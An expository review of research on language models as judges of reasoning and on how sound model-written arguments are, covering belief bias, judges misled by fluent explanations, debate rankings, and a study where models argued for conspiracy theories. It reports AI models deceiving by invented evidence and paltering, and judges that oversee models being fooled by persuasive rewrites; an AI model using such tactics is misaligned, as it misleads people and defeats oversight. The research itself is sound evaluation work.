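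Existing data rarely shows which kind of disagreement it contains. Asking the same people again would help to tell, since someone with a settled perspective should repeat their answer and someone who guessed often won't. Toledo and colleagues collected a second set of judgements on 500 pairs months later, which correlated at 0.81 with the first. But they compared one crowd's votes with another's, so the result shows that the average is stable and gives little evidence about whether individuals would repeat their answers.

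Asking raters for their reasons also reduces disagreement, as it did with Calvo Figueras and Agerri's annotators, so at least some of it is avoidable. A rater who has to explain a low score for the school argument might write "shift workers" or "I hate mornings", and only the first is a reason to doubt the parent's reasoning.

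## Can language models judge reasoning without being swayed by the conclusion or the style?

Researchers also use language models to rate arguments. Like a human rater, a model judge could give the school argument a high mark for its reasoning, its conclusion or its style. Experimenters can find out which was responsible by changing one and keeping the others the same.

### Agreement with people

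Ocampo and colleagues gave the pairs of arguments in Webis-ArgQuality-20 to twelve open-weight models, none newer than early 2025, and asked them the same questions that the crowd workers had answered. They used the Bradley–Terry model to turn each language model's choices into a ranking and compared it with the ranking based on people's choices.

The best judge, Llama 3.3 70B with three worked examples in its prompt, had a kappa of 0.493. Random answers normally have a kappa of about 0, but in this study they scored about 0.29, and always answering "A" scored between 0.41 and 0.44, so 0.493 indicates weaker agreement here than the moderate agreement it would usually indicate. Llama agreed with people on 53% of pairs, and always answering "A" would have agreed on 46% to 48%. If Llama used the three answers about as often as people did, an ordinary kappa would be roughly 0.2.

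The rankings are better evidence that the model detects something. Llama's ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.477 with the human one (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation) and a Kendall correlation of 0.327. Always answering "A" gave a Spearman correlation of 0.12. The Bradley–Terry model combines judgements from many pairs, so errors on single pairs partly cancel out. Each pair had only one human judgement, so nobody knows how high an ideal judge could score.

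The ranking from another large model, Qwen2.5-72B, correlated at 0.82 with Llama's but only at 0.47 with people's. This gap could come from noise in the human labels or from standards that the two models share but people don't. Llama also matched people about equally well on logical quality (0.479), rhetorical quality (0.488) and dialectical quality (0.464), which might happen if it couldn't tell cogency from persuasiveness. The prompts didn't include an instruction to ignore the other two dimensions when rating one, and Ocampo and colleagues acknowledge that a model might rate logical quality by how confident the phrasing is.

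The judges were mostly stable when they repeated the task. Ocampo and colleagues report that answers differed in at most 7.75% of cases over three runs, but this figure counts only the pairs that received all three possible answers. The least stable judge, Mistral 22B, gave the same answer in all three runs on 35% of pairs. Llama, when given examples, gave the same answer every time on every pair. So did the much smaller Mistral 7B, but the correlation between its ranking and people's never exceeded 0.23.

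An earlier study, *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues, 2024), also found high consistency but uneven agreement. The researchers had GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 score the 304 arguments of the fifteen-dimension corpus. Repeated runs of PaLM 2 agreed with one another at an alpha of up to 0.99, compared with 0.40 for the three human experts. To compare the models with people, the researchers kept only arguments to which all three experts, or all three students in a second group, had given the same score. This left 53 to 136 arguments per dimension, probably the easiest ones. PaLM 2 reached an alpha of 0.71 on appropriateness and global relevance, but GPT-3.5 disagreed systematically with the experts on local and global sufficiency. The school argument is weakest on sufficiency, so these early judges did worst on the question that matters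 most for it.

Mirzakhmedova and colleagues also recommend adding model ratings to human ones, because adding five PaLM 2 runs to the experts' ratings raised alpha, a measure of agreement, from 0.40 to 0.50. But the five runs were nearly identical, and adding enough copies of any set of ratings raises the average agreement. Adding only one run lowered alpha to 0.37.

Agreement with people is a limited test of a judge, because the judge could copy people's biases. Logic problems avoid this problem because their correct answers don't depend on anyone's opinion.

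### Belief bias

A syllogism is a short deductive argument with two premises and a conclusion. The following two examples set logic against common knowledge:

- **Valid, with an unbelievable conclusion:** All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore whales walk.
- **Invalid, with a believable conclusion:** All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers.

The first argument is valid because its conclusion would have to be true if both premises were. The second has the same form as "All insects need oxygen, mice need oxygen, therefore mice are insects", which hardly anyone would accept. In 1983, the psychologists Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard documented how people judge such arguments partly by whether they find the conclusion believable.

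In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. They wrote 40 and made three variants of each, one with nonsense words such as "blargs" and "zimons", one with the premises in the opposite order, and one with both changes. They measured belief bias as each model's accuracy when logic and believability pointed to the same answer minus its accuracy when they conflicted. The average gap was 10.8 percentage points. GPT-OSS-20B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-4.6 each had a gap of less than 2 points.

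The average is hard to interpret because the measure is also affected by a general preference for one answer. The researchers count nonsense conclusions as unbelievable, so only 38 of the 160 conclusions are believable, and most of the conflicting cases are valid arguments. A judge that says "invalid" too readily will fail these cases even if the believability of the conclusion doesn't influence it. The last two rows of the table, calculated from the number of items of each kind, show how large this effect can be.

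| Judge | Accuracy, logic and belief agree | Accuracy, logic and belief conflict | Gap (points) | Valid arguments recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0% | 35.2% | +46.9 | 16.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3% | 53.6% | +31.6 | 46.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99.7% | 91.8% | +7.9 | 91.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0% | 98.6% | +1.4 | 98.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.2% | 98.4% | +0.8 | 99.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61.7% | 75.4% | −13.7 | 93.1% |
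| Always "invalid" | 78.0% | 25.6% | +52.4 | 0% |
| Always "valid" | 22.0% | 74.4% | −52.4 | 100% |

The results for Llama 3.2 3B, which look extremely biased, are close to those of a judge that always answers "invalid". Gemma 3 27B appears to be biased in the opposite direction, since it accepted more than half of the invalid arguments as well as most of the valid ones. The best models' results don't have this problem, because those models were almost always right. Llama 3.3 70B, the best judge in Ocampo and colleagues' study, recognised fewer than half of the valid syllogisms.

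A fairer measure compares valid arguments only with valid ones and invalid arguments only with invalid ones. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, define the content effect as

CE = ½ × ([A(valid, plausible) − A(valid, implausible)] + [A(invalid, implausible) − A(invalid, plausible)]),

where A is the model's accuracy on each group. A judge that always gives the same answer has a content effect of 0, and one that goes entirely by plausibility has a content effect of 1. The table shows how Qwen2.5-32B did, first when it answered immediately and then when it wrote out its reasoning.

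| Syllogisms | Immediate answer | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible conclusion | 100.0% | 98.7% |
| Valid, implausible conclusion | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Invalid, plausible conclusion | 67.5% | 86.6% |
| Invalid, implausible conclusion | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| Content effect | 0.348 | 0.096 |

When models answered immediately, implausible conclusions lowered their accuracy on valid arguments by 39 points, and plausible conclusions lowered their accuracy on invalid arguments by about 31. Most of this large bias disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. For Qwen3-14B, a newer model trained to reason at length, the content effect, which measures this bias, fell from 0.213 to 0.014.

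Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked inside the models for a cause. A model processes text as long lists of numbers called activations. They averaged the activations recorded when a model was about to answer "valid" and subtracted the average for "invalid". The difference is a direction in activation space that represents the model's judgment of validity. They found a direction for plausibility in the same way, by asking the models whether single statements were true.

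The validity and plausibility directions had a cosine similarity of 0.48 to 0.64 in the two main models. The similarity between validity and two control concepts was between −0.17 and 0.13. Adding or subtracting the plausibility direction while a model judged validity flipped many of its verdicts, so the overlap can cause errors. Models and prompts with more similar directions also tended to have larger content effects.

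When the models reasoned step by step, the content effect shrank but the directions remained about as similar, so written reasoning seems to compensate for the overlap without removing it. Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that the overlap comes from training texts, in which most valid arguments also have true premises, but they did not test this. They reduced the bias directly by adding a vector that separates the two tasks, which lowered Qwen2.5-32B's content effect from 0.348 to 0.072 with about the same accuracy. This method requires access to a model's activations, which outside users of a closed model don't have.

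Belief bias has since become the subject of a competition. Task 11 at SemEval-2026, part of a series of shared tasks for language technology, asked for systems that classify syllogisms as valid or invalid, and penalised bias heavily:

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect)).

Accuracy and the content effect are both in percentage points. A system with 95% accuracy and no content effect scores 95, but with a content effect of 3 points it scores about 40. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (Akinfaderin and Diallo, 2026) describes an entry in which five combinations of model and prompt voted on each syllogism. In the team's cross-validation on 960 syllogisms, the vote reached 93.4% accuracy, with a content effect of 3.39 and a score of 39.12. Letting a formal logic solver decide close votes improved these to 94.3%, 2.85 and 41.88. The drop in the content effect is less than half its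 standard deviation across the five parts of the data, so it may be due to chance.

Under the scoring rule, a judge that was right exactly half the time on every kind of syllogism would score 50 and beat both versions of this system. (A judge that guessed at random would score much less, because its accuracy would differ by a few points from one kind to another.) The competition's measure of content effect also seems to reflect more than the influence of belief. The solver working alone had a content effect of 26.28, although believability hardly changed its accuracy. It did far worse on valid arguments than on invalid ones, which evidently raises the content effect too.

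### Fluent reasoning

Most model-written arguments have much more text between the question and the conclusion than a three-sentence syllogism does. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, tested how this text affects a model judging the answer. One model answered 500 factual questions from a standard collection, and other models judged each answer, once on its own and once with the reasoning that led to it. The table shows the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted, calculated from the published figures.

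| Judge | Qwen3-8B's answers, alone | With its reasoning | DeepSeek-V3.1's answers, alone | With its reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 23% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 17% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 18% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 12% | 63% |

When the small model Qwen3-8B wrote the reasoning, the two strongest judges used it to catch errors, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted only 8% of the wrong answers. When the much stronger DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote it, every judge did far worse with the reasoning than without it. Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's reasoning looks plausible and well structured even when the answer is wrong. The DeepSeek results (the right-hand columns) matter more for oversight, because the models that most need checking will write well. However, the judges had to give their verdicts immediately and might have done better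 with time to reason.

Tu and colleagues then inserted four true but irrelevant statements at the start of Qwen3-8B's reasoning, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. GPT-4o's acceptance rate for the answers fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, and DeepSeek-V3.1's fell from 24.4% to 1.0%. Putting the same statements at the end of the reasoning lowered GPT-4o's rate only to 39.2%. Irrelevant statements look odd, but they don't weaken the reasons given for an answer. Making the statements false had no consistent effect. GPT-4o accepted 13.4% of answers when one of the four was false and 23.4% when all four were.

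Newer judges have a similar weakness. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3, an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and asked them whether the answer was correct. The researchers changed only the explanation that came with the answer, so any change in the verdict must have come from the explanation or from chance.

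Without an explanation, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers on average. With a plain justification they rejected 29.7%. They also became less likely to reject correct answers, with the rate falling from 23.3% to 12.6%. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates a judge's ability to tell right from wrong from its general willingness to say yes. It uses two quantities:

- discriminability, d′ = z(W) − z(C)
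- criterion, c = ½ × [z(W) + z(C)]

W is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects, C is the share of correct answers that it rejects, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, with z(0.5) = 0. A lower c means a more lenient judge. With the average rates above, d′ rises from 0.54 to 0.61 and c falls from −0.46 to −0.84. The explanations made the judges more lenient but left their ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones about the same. Because the judges accepted more correct answers as well as more wrong ones, their overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points, so a developer who tracks only accuracy could miss the change.

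Even if judges should be influenced by reasons, the mere presence of an explanation was no evidence for an answer in this experiment, because the same model wrote a supporting explanation for every answer, right or wrong. The judges could have benefited from the explanations only by checking their claims against the image.

Cai and colleagues tried 41 persuasion techniques, and the ones that other models rated as more rhetorical did not mislead the judges more. Threats lowered the judges' rejection rate for wrong answers by 15.2 points, and dense information lowered it by 14.4. On average, deliberate persuasion worked no better than a plain justification. Vague text that could accompany any answer made the judges slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from a different question made them much stricter. The judges therefore respond to content, at least to whether an explanation supports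 the answer it accompanies.

Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. Luna became better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, but was misled on a separate set of questions. Warning the judges to be careful, or having them solve the problem first, gave limited protection that varied by model.

In *BIASSCOPE*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite the wrong answers themselves instead of adding an explanation. The rewrites were meant to appeal to a suspected bias, such as a preference for novel information, while keeping the outcome the same. Across seven open models acting as judges, the average error rate on JudgeBench, a test of paired right and wrong answers, rose by 6.9 points. Some increase was guaranteed, because the researchers kept only biases that had raised the error rate on the same test.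 They also built a harder version of JudgeBench from such rewrites, and four of the five leading models they tried did no better on it than random guessing.

### Mathematics and formal proof

In Lai and colleagues' experiment, the judges initially made the fewest errors on mathematics, but rewriting the wrong answers also reduced their performance most there, by 11.1 points. This is surprising because mathematics should be the easiest subject in which to judge reasoning. Each step of a proof or calculation either follows from earlier ones or doesn't, and a reader can check it without knowing any facts outside mathematics.

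Tu and colleagues also ran their experiment on mathematics. On grade-school problems, the accuracy of Qwen3-14B's verdicts rose from 72.6% to 94.0% when it saw the working, but only because it accepted 99% of the answers, 94% of which were correct. Accepting nearly everything would not raise accuracy on a set of harder problems with 70 right and 70 wrong answers. On that set, seeing the working lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 80.0% to 56.4% and GPT-4o's from 95.7% to 90.0%, but raised Llama 3.1 8B's from 52.9% to 63.6%. Showing the steps helps little if the judge doesn't check them, and these judges could not write anything before giving their verdict.

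These verdicts are all about the answer, so they don't show whether the judges would notice a flawed step behind a correct answer. Tu and colleagues point out that such cases are to be expected, because developers usually train reasoning models only on whether the final answer is right. The *ReasoningFlow* study found some. Judges probably miss many of them, because the models in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* did worse when they had to justify their verdicts. A judge that can't locate the fault in a bad proof is likely to overlook one when the conclusion looks right.

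A formal checker doesn't have this problem, because it tests only whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Z3, the solver in Akinfaderin and Diallo's system, tests a syllogism by searching for a situation in which both premises are true and the conclusion is false. The whale argument is valid because no such situation exists. The rose argument is invalid because its premises could still be true if roses needed water but weren't flowers. Z3 receives each term as a symbol with no meaning, so replacing the terms with nonsense words such as "blargs" wouldn't change the results. Proof assistants such as Lean similarly accept a mathematical proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier results, so persuasive writing can't make up for a missing step.

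Z3 still needs the prose translated into symbols, and Akinfaderin and Diallo used a language model for this. One of their syllogisms begins, "There are no humans that are not made of glass." This means all humans are made of glass, but the model translated it as "No humans are made of glass", so Z3 correctly found that the conclusion didn't follow from the premises it was given. In all 11 cases where Z3 overruled a correct vote, it rejected a valid argument.

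This pattern arises because a translation error nearly always breaks a valid argument but seldom makes an invalid one valid. On its own, the solver correctly classified 97.6% of the invalid syllogisms but only 52.2% of the valid ones. These figures imply that about 96% of its "valid" verdicts were correct, compared with about two thirds of its "invalid" verdicts. When a machine does the translation, a "valid" verdict is therefore much more reliable than an "invalid" one.

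Formal checking would achieve little for the school argument. The argument would fail a validity check in Z3, as nearly any defeasible argument would, and adding a premise to make it valid would only move the doubt to that premise.

### Does judging the reasoning require knowing the answer?

Tu and colleagues argue that a judge that can't tell whether an answer is correct is unlikely to judge the reasoning reliably either. Checking the reasoning means verifying several facts and catching subtle errors of logic, which is usually harder than checking one answer. If they are right, model judges are least useful when they can't tell whether an answer is correct, which is when people overseeing models most need their help.

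Their experiments don't test this claim, because the judges never rated the reasoning itself. The results partly fit the claim. The judges that knew more of the answers did better when they read Qwen3-8B's reasoning, and the weaker ones did worse. But DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning misled the knowledgeable judges as well.

Judging an inference doesn't require knowing whether its conclusion is true. Half of Poddar and colleagues' syllogisms use nonsense words, so nobody can check a statement such as "some zimons are not glorps" against facts. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 99.6% of all the syllogisms correctly, so it must have been right about at least 99% of the nonsense ones. Similarly, a proof assistant can verify the proof of a previously unsettled theorem.

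The claim is more plausible for premises. A judge that knows nothing about sleep research can't tell whether the figures on sleep and marks are real, and a made-up study may look as good to it as a genuine one. It can still notice that the parent cites no study, or that Lee's expertise doesn't cover buses. A judge that doesn't know the subject can therefore find some of an argument's flaws much more easily than it can confirm that the argument is good.

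Knowing the answer does not guarantee good judgement. Cai and colleagues found that persuasive explanations led judges to accept wrong answers even to easy questions that the judges answered correctly on their own. Knowledge can even make judgement worse. When Qwen2.5-32B answered immediately, it recognised 98.0% of invalid syllogisms with implausible conclusions, but only 67.5% of those with plausible conclusions.

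## Do model-written arguments hold up as well as they persuade?

People generally find model-written arguments persuasive. It is less clear how well those arguments would survive questioning, because few experiments have measured both things.

Poor reasoning in model-written arguments used to be easier to spot. In September 2020, *The Guardian* published an opinion piece by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on why people should not fear AI. The newspaper's editors assembled the piece from eight outputs. In *How persuasive is AI-generated argumentation?*, Hinton and Wagemans found an argument in nine of the piece's 17 paragraphs and examined five of those arguments in detail. Only one of the five was relevant, said something new, used clear language, and had an acceptable premise that supported its conclusion.

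The faults were easy to see. One argument was circular, claiming that people don't have to worry about AI because they have nothing to fear from it. Another relied on the authority of an unnamed American reader. The argument that passed was that GPT-3 is a servant of humans because it does only what they program it to do. This doesn't show that GPT-3 is harmless, since people can program a machine to harm others. Hinton and Wagemans concluded that arguments like these were unlikely to persuade anyone. Later models make such obvious mistakes less often, so a reader's impression is a less reliable guide to whether the reasoning is sound.

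### Prakken's rules for a persuasion dialogue

*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison between how well arguments persuade and how well they hold up. It presents PERSUASIO, a debating platform that ranks the same debaters twice, once by readers' opinions and once by the formal rules of the debate.

The rules are for a persuasion dialogue, in which people with different opinions try to win each other over. Prakken (2006), in *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue*, reviewed the systems that philosophers and computer scientists had proposed for regulating these dialogues. The table lists the six most common moves. Each speaker also has a public record of commitments, the statements they have made or accepted and not withdrawn.

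| Move | Example from a debate about the school argument | Effect on the speaker's commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | "Our schools should open at 10." | Adds the claim |
| Why | "Why should they?" | None |
| Since | "Because pupils who sleep longer get better marks." | Adds the reasons |
| Concede | "True, they do get better marks." | Adds the other side's statement |
| Retract | "I no longer think they should open at 10." | Removes the statement |
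| Question | "Do you think pupils would go to bed later?" | None |

The rules also limit the replies. When a board member asks "why?", for example, the parent has to give a reason or retract the claim. The board member can concede the premise that long sleepers get better marks and still argue against the proposal because of the buses. The debate ends when the parent retracts the proposal or the board member concedes it. In PERSUASIO, both speakers begin with their own claim, so each can lose by retracting that claim or by conceding the opponent's.

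Prakken calls a system "pure persuasion" if the result depends only on the participants' commitments at the end. He contrasts this with systems in which someone else can decide, as when a court convicts a defendant who still claims to be innocent. Commitments also don't have to match beliefs, so a guilty defendant can keep claiming innocence without breaking the rules. A few of the systems he reviews settle the result by checking whether the disputed claim follows logically from what the two sides have jointly accepted, but PERSUASIO does not.

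### The two rankings

Robinson and colleagues ran 192 debates: 144 between models, 36 between a student and a model, and 12 between students. The 13 students were computer science undergraduates at the University of Liverpool, and they did not know whether their opponent was human. Every debate was about the trade-offs of government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare, with one speaker arguing from the left and the other from the right. Speakers had up to five sentences per turn. A debate with no winner after 40 turns, or after 30 minutes if a student took part, counted as a draw.

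The models were GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium, each in three configurations. In the basic one, a single model wrote the replies. In the second, several agents wrote candidate sentences for each permitted move and another agent chose the most persuasive. The third added retrieval, which supplied a matching persona and political arguments from a database.

For the readers' ranking, people compared two speakers who had argued for the same political side in different debates. They saw four consecutive turns from each debate and said which speaker was more persuasive. Seven people judged each of 1,386 pairs of excerpts, for a total of 9,702 judgements. The researchers then fitted one Bradley–Terry model to these judgements and another to the results of the debates, counting a draw as half a win for each side.

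| Debater | Rank with readers | Rank under the formal rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, agents and retrieval | 1 | 13 |
| Grok 3, agents and retrieval | 2 | 14 |
| GPT-4o, basic | 3 | 4 |
| Grok 3, agents | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-4o, agents | 5 | 11 |
| Mistral Medium, agents and retrieval | 6 | 5 |
| Mistral Medium, agents | 7 | 8 |
| Mistral Medium, basic | 8 | 2 |
| Grok 3, basic | 9 | 12 |
| Student 4 | 10 | 20 |
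| Student 7 | 11 | 21 |
| Student 8 | 12 | 7 |
| Student 5 | 13 | 9 |
| Student 2 | 14 | 6 |
| Student 10 | 15 | 1 |
| Six other students | 16–21 | 15–19 and 22 |
| Student 9 | 22 | 10 |

Readers ranked all nine model configurations above every student, but a student came first under the formal rules. Robinson and colleagues write that humans took six of the top ten places under those rules, although their table shows five. They conclude that polish makes model-written arguments compelling without reliably making them sound, and they suspect that preference training is partly responsible.

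### Does the formal ranking show that the models reason badly?

Under the formal rules, the models still ranked higher than the students on average, with a mean rank of 8.0 against 13.9, and students took all of the last eight places. The model ranked higher in 90 of the 117 possible pairings of a model configuration with a student. Readers had already put the models in the top nine places, so as a group the models could not have ranked any higher under the formal rules.

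The two rankings put 88 of the 231 possible pairs of debaters (38%) in opposite orders. If the rankings were unrelated, about half the pairs would be in opposite orders.

| Pairs of debaters | Pairs | Opposite order in the two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| A model and a student | 117 | 27 (23%) |
| Two students | 78 | 39 (50%) |
| Two model configurations | 36 | 22 (61%) |

Both rankings tend to put models above students, but they show no visible agreement on the order within each group. This may be because persuading readers and winning under the rules are different skills. The formal ranking may instead be mostly noise, which is quite possible for the students because they filled only 60 places in the debates, fewer than five each on average. If 13 equally good students each had five debates and every debate was a coin toss, the chance that at least one would win all five is about one in three.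 Robinson and colleagues ran no significance tests and acknowledge that they can't say whether the differences between the rankings exceed chance. They also advise caution about the basic Mistral Medium's second place, because that configuration never debated a student.

The readers' ranking is more stable. Agreement between individual readers was low (an alpha of 0.19), but every pair of debaters received 42 judgements, and left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning readers ranked the debaters in nearly the same order. However, readers saw only four turns. They might have changed their minds about a fluent speaker who failed to answer an objection later in the debate.

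A larger sample would make the formal ranking more precise, but the ranking still wouldn't measure how well the debaters reason. A debater in PERSUASIO loses only by conceding or retracting its position, and the model debaters decided for themselves whether they had done so. Suppose the parent answers every objection by repeating that Dr Lee recommends 10 a.m. The parent doesn't lose by doing this, even if the board points out that Lee has studied only adult shift workers. A more honest parent who retracts the proposal on hearing this does lose, even though retracting it was reasonable.

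A speaker may also give up a claim that was right. *Who Flips?* (2026) tested whether models keep correct answers when they meet plausible but wrong counterarguments. The models were more likely to abandon correct answers on moral disputes and law than on mathematics, and PERSUASIO's political topic is closer to moral disputes and law. Some models also give up more readily than others. According to *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026), some newer models resisted social pressure that had worked on earlier ones, and withdrew a claim only after further challenges. The formal ranking could therefore change if a newer model gave up less readily, even if its reasoning stayed the same.

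The instructions may also have affected the results. Robinson and colleagues told the agent choosing the final sentences that conceding and retracting were the least persuasive moves, which probably discouraged the only moves that lose a debate. A language model also classified each sentence as one of the six moves, and a wrongly identified concession could decide a debate. In a test on 60 sentences, the best classifier had an F1 of only about 0.6. It mainly confused "why" with "question", which matters little for the result, but its F1 was still only about 0.75 without those two moves.

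Other experiments instruct the debaters not to concede. One is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), where a judge picks the winner, so the result depends on how good the judge is. Checking whether the claim follows from the debaters' joint commitments, as some of the systems in Prakken's review do, would at least test the inference, but a false premise that both sides believed would still pass.

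### When raters score the arguments one by one

Raters can also score each argument directly, without waiting for a debater to give up. In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, de Wynter and Yuan (2025) had raters do this for 51 debates. In ten, a person debated ChatGPT, and in 28, a person debated GPT-4 Turbo, whose instructions included formal dialogue rules. The other 13 were between models. Five professional annotators, who didn't know that some debaters were models, picked out the arguments and judged whether the reasons were relevant, whether they made the conclusion more likely, and whether the speaker had dealt with any counterarguments. These questions are close to the standards of relevance and sufficiency and the dialectical standard.

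In the debates between a person and a model, the annotators rated 51% of the model's arguments as particularly good, compared with 31% of the person's. This is evidence that models do more than sound better, because the annotators were looking at the reasons and agreed closely with one another (a weighted kappa of 0.86). But the annotators weren't asked whether the premises were true. The human debaters were also amateurs typing their replies on the spot, so a model could beat them without arguing especially well. Despite rating the model's arguments higher, the annotators chose the model as the winner 37% of the time and the person 39% of the time, and called the rest draws.

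de Wynter and Yuan also had 15 people listen to audio versions of the debates, so that typing and layout could not influence them. The five who didn't know that AI was involved reported changing their position 62% of the time. The ten who knew, five of whom also knew which speakers were models, did so about 34% of the time. Each group heard the same arguments, so the cogency of the arguments can't explain the gap. With five people in a group, differences between the individuals might.

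The paper is best known for its further claim that a model can sustain a convincing debate without understanding it. To test this, the researchers asked four models to label the same transcripts that the annotators labeled. The models' agreement with the annotators ranged from a weighted kappa of 0 to 0.6. GPT-4o called 2% of the debates draws, compared with 24% for people. People chose the side with the highest total argument score as the winner in 73% of debates, but DeepSeek-R1 did so in only 35%.

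These are signs of a poor judge, but the four models were not the ones that had debated, so the experiment doesn't show that any single model can debate but not judge. Disagreeing with annotators is also weak evidence about understanding. De Wynter and Yuan concluded in the 2025 version of their paper that models "do not understand the dialogue", but in the version published in 2026 they say that models are unable to show comprehension. In any case, an argument's cogency doesn't depend on what its author understands. The author's understanding matters more when the author has to answer an objection.

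### Persuading people of false conclusions

If persuasive arguments were usually cogent, people should be harder to persuade of false claims, which have less good evidence to support them. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a model instructed to argue for or against the theory, and rated their belief again. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false.

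The table gives the average change in belief, and the share of the model's factual claims that the fact-check found false when the model argued for the theory.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
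| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

Without the instruction to be accurate, the models moved people towards the theories about as far as they moved people away from them. The last three models had explicit permission to invent evidence. In the first two experiments, participants also rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than the arguments against them. The paper is inconsistent about this, because its combined analysis of all four experiments reports higher overall ratings for the models that argued against the theories.

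A fourth recent model, GPT-5.2, argued for the theory in only 21% of the conversations in which it was supposed to. It usually argued against the theory instead, so belief fell by 14 points. Developers can therefore make models less likely to argue for falsehoods, but this doesn't show whether people can recognise a bad argument when a model does write one.

Many of these arguments failed on acceptability because their premises were false. Participants could hardly check the premises mid-conversation, and some of the arguments might have been reasonable if the invented facts had been real. The instruction to be accurate reduced the average gain in belief by about 60% without noticeably weakening the arguments against the theories. This was partly because GPT-4o no longer argued for the theory in about 15% of conversations. When it did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of the standard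 model's effect.

The part that remained is harder to deal with. Costello and colleagues attribute it to paltering, the use of true statements to mislead. In the first two experiments, even the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief in the theory by about 11 points. A paltering argument can have acceptable and relevant premises but still be insufficient because it omits facts that point the other way. If a parent cites the one trial in which a 10 a.m. start raised marks and omits four in which it didn't, a fact-checker would find no errors. A board member would expose the omission by asking whether other trials had the same result.

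### Evidence that good arguments still have an advantage

The same experiments also found differences in favour of the truth. With the first model, arguments for and against the theories changed ratings equally on average, but 16% of people who heard the case against a theory changed their rating by at least 40 points in the direction argued, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Arguments for the theories more often produced small changes, perhaps because they persuaded people only that the theory might have some merit.

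The effect was also reversible. After the first experiment, participants who had heard the case for a theory learned that the model had misled them, and another conversation corrected its false claims. Their belief fell by 19 points and ended about 6 points below its starting level. The corrections may have caused this drop, but people could also have turned against the theory because they learned that the model had misled them.

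People were more cautious about what they would share. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. Hearing the case against a theory lowered the share who would post in support of it by 24 percentage points and raised the share who would post against it by 22. Hearing Claude, Gemini or Grok argue for a theory raised the share who would post in support by only 4 to 9 points, and none of these increases was statistically significant.

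Costello and colleagues cite research suggesting that models persuade mainly by supplying many relevant facts. This is a good reason to change one's mind when the facts are real and fairly chosen. But because people respond to evidence, invented evidence also persuades them.

Persuasiveness and accuracy can also improve together. *ARGUS* (Hu, 2026) describes a system designed to write persuasive arguments by modelling the audience's beliefs, planning a rhetorical strategy and searching the web for evidence on each point. The system was tested on Reddit posts that invited counterarguments. Compared with simply asking DeepSeek-V3.2 for an argument, it raised the model's persuasiveness score from 3.16 to 3.94 out of 5 and its factual accuracy score from 3.38 to 3.65. However, GPT-5.4 gave both scores, so the more persuasive writing may itself have raised the accuracy score.

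### Asking the critical questions

Arguments written by models often look like reasoning. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, found appeals to logic in 68.9% of replies from five models in simulated everyday conversations, compared with 22.6% of people's replies to similar questions on Reddit. These figures include any appeal to logic, whether or not the reasoning is sound, so a circular argument could count.

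Models may also give less space to objections. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compared the structure of long debate texts written by people and models. People followed one paragraph of rebuttal with another about twice as often as models did, and models moved straight from support to a proposal more than twice as often as people did. We would expect this pattern if models mention objections without dealing with them, although a short rebuttal can still be a good one.

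To find out whether a model-written argument holds up, someone has to question it, and the persuasion experiments did not fully do this. Debaters in PERSUASIO could ask "why?", but nobody scored the answers. Annotators in de Wynter and Yuan's study checked whether a speaker had answered the counterarguments that came up, but these may not have been the most serious ones. Costello and colleagues checked the claims but not the inferences. Hinton and Wagemans asked suitable questions of each argument, but they answered the questions themselves instead of putting them to GPT-3.

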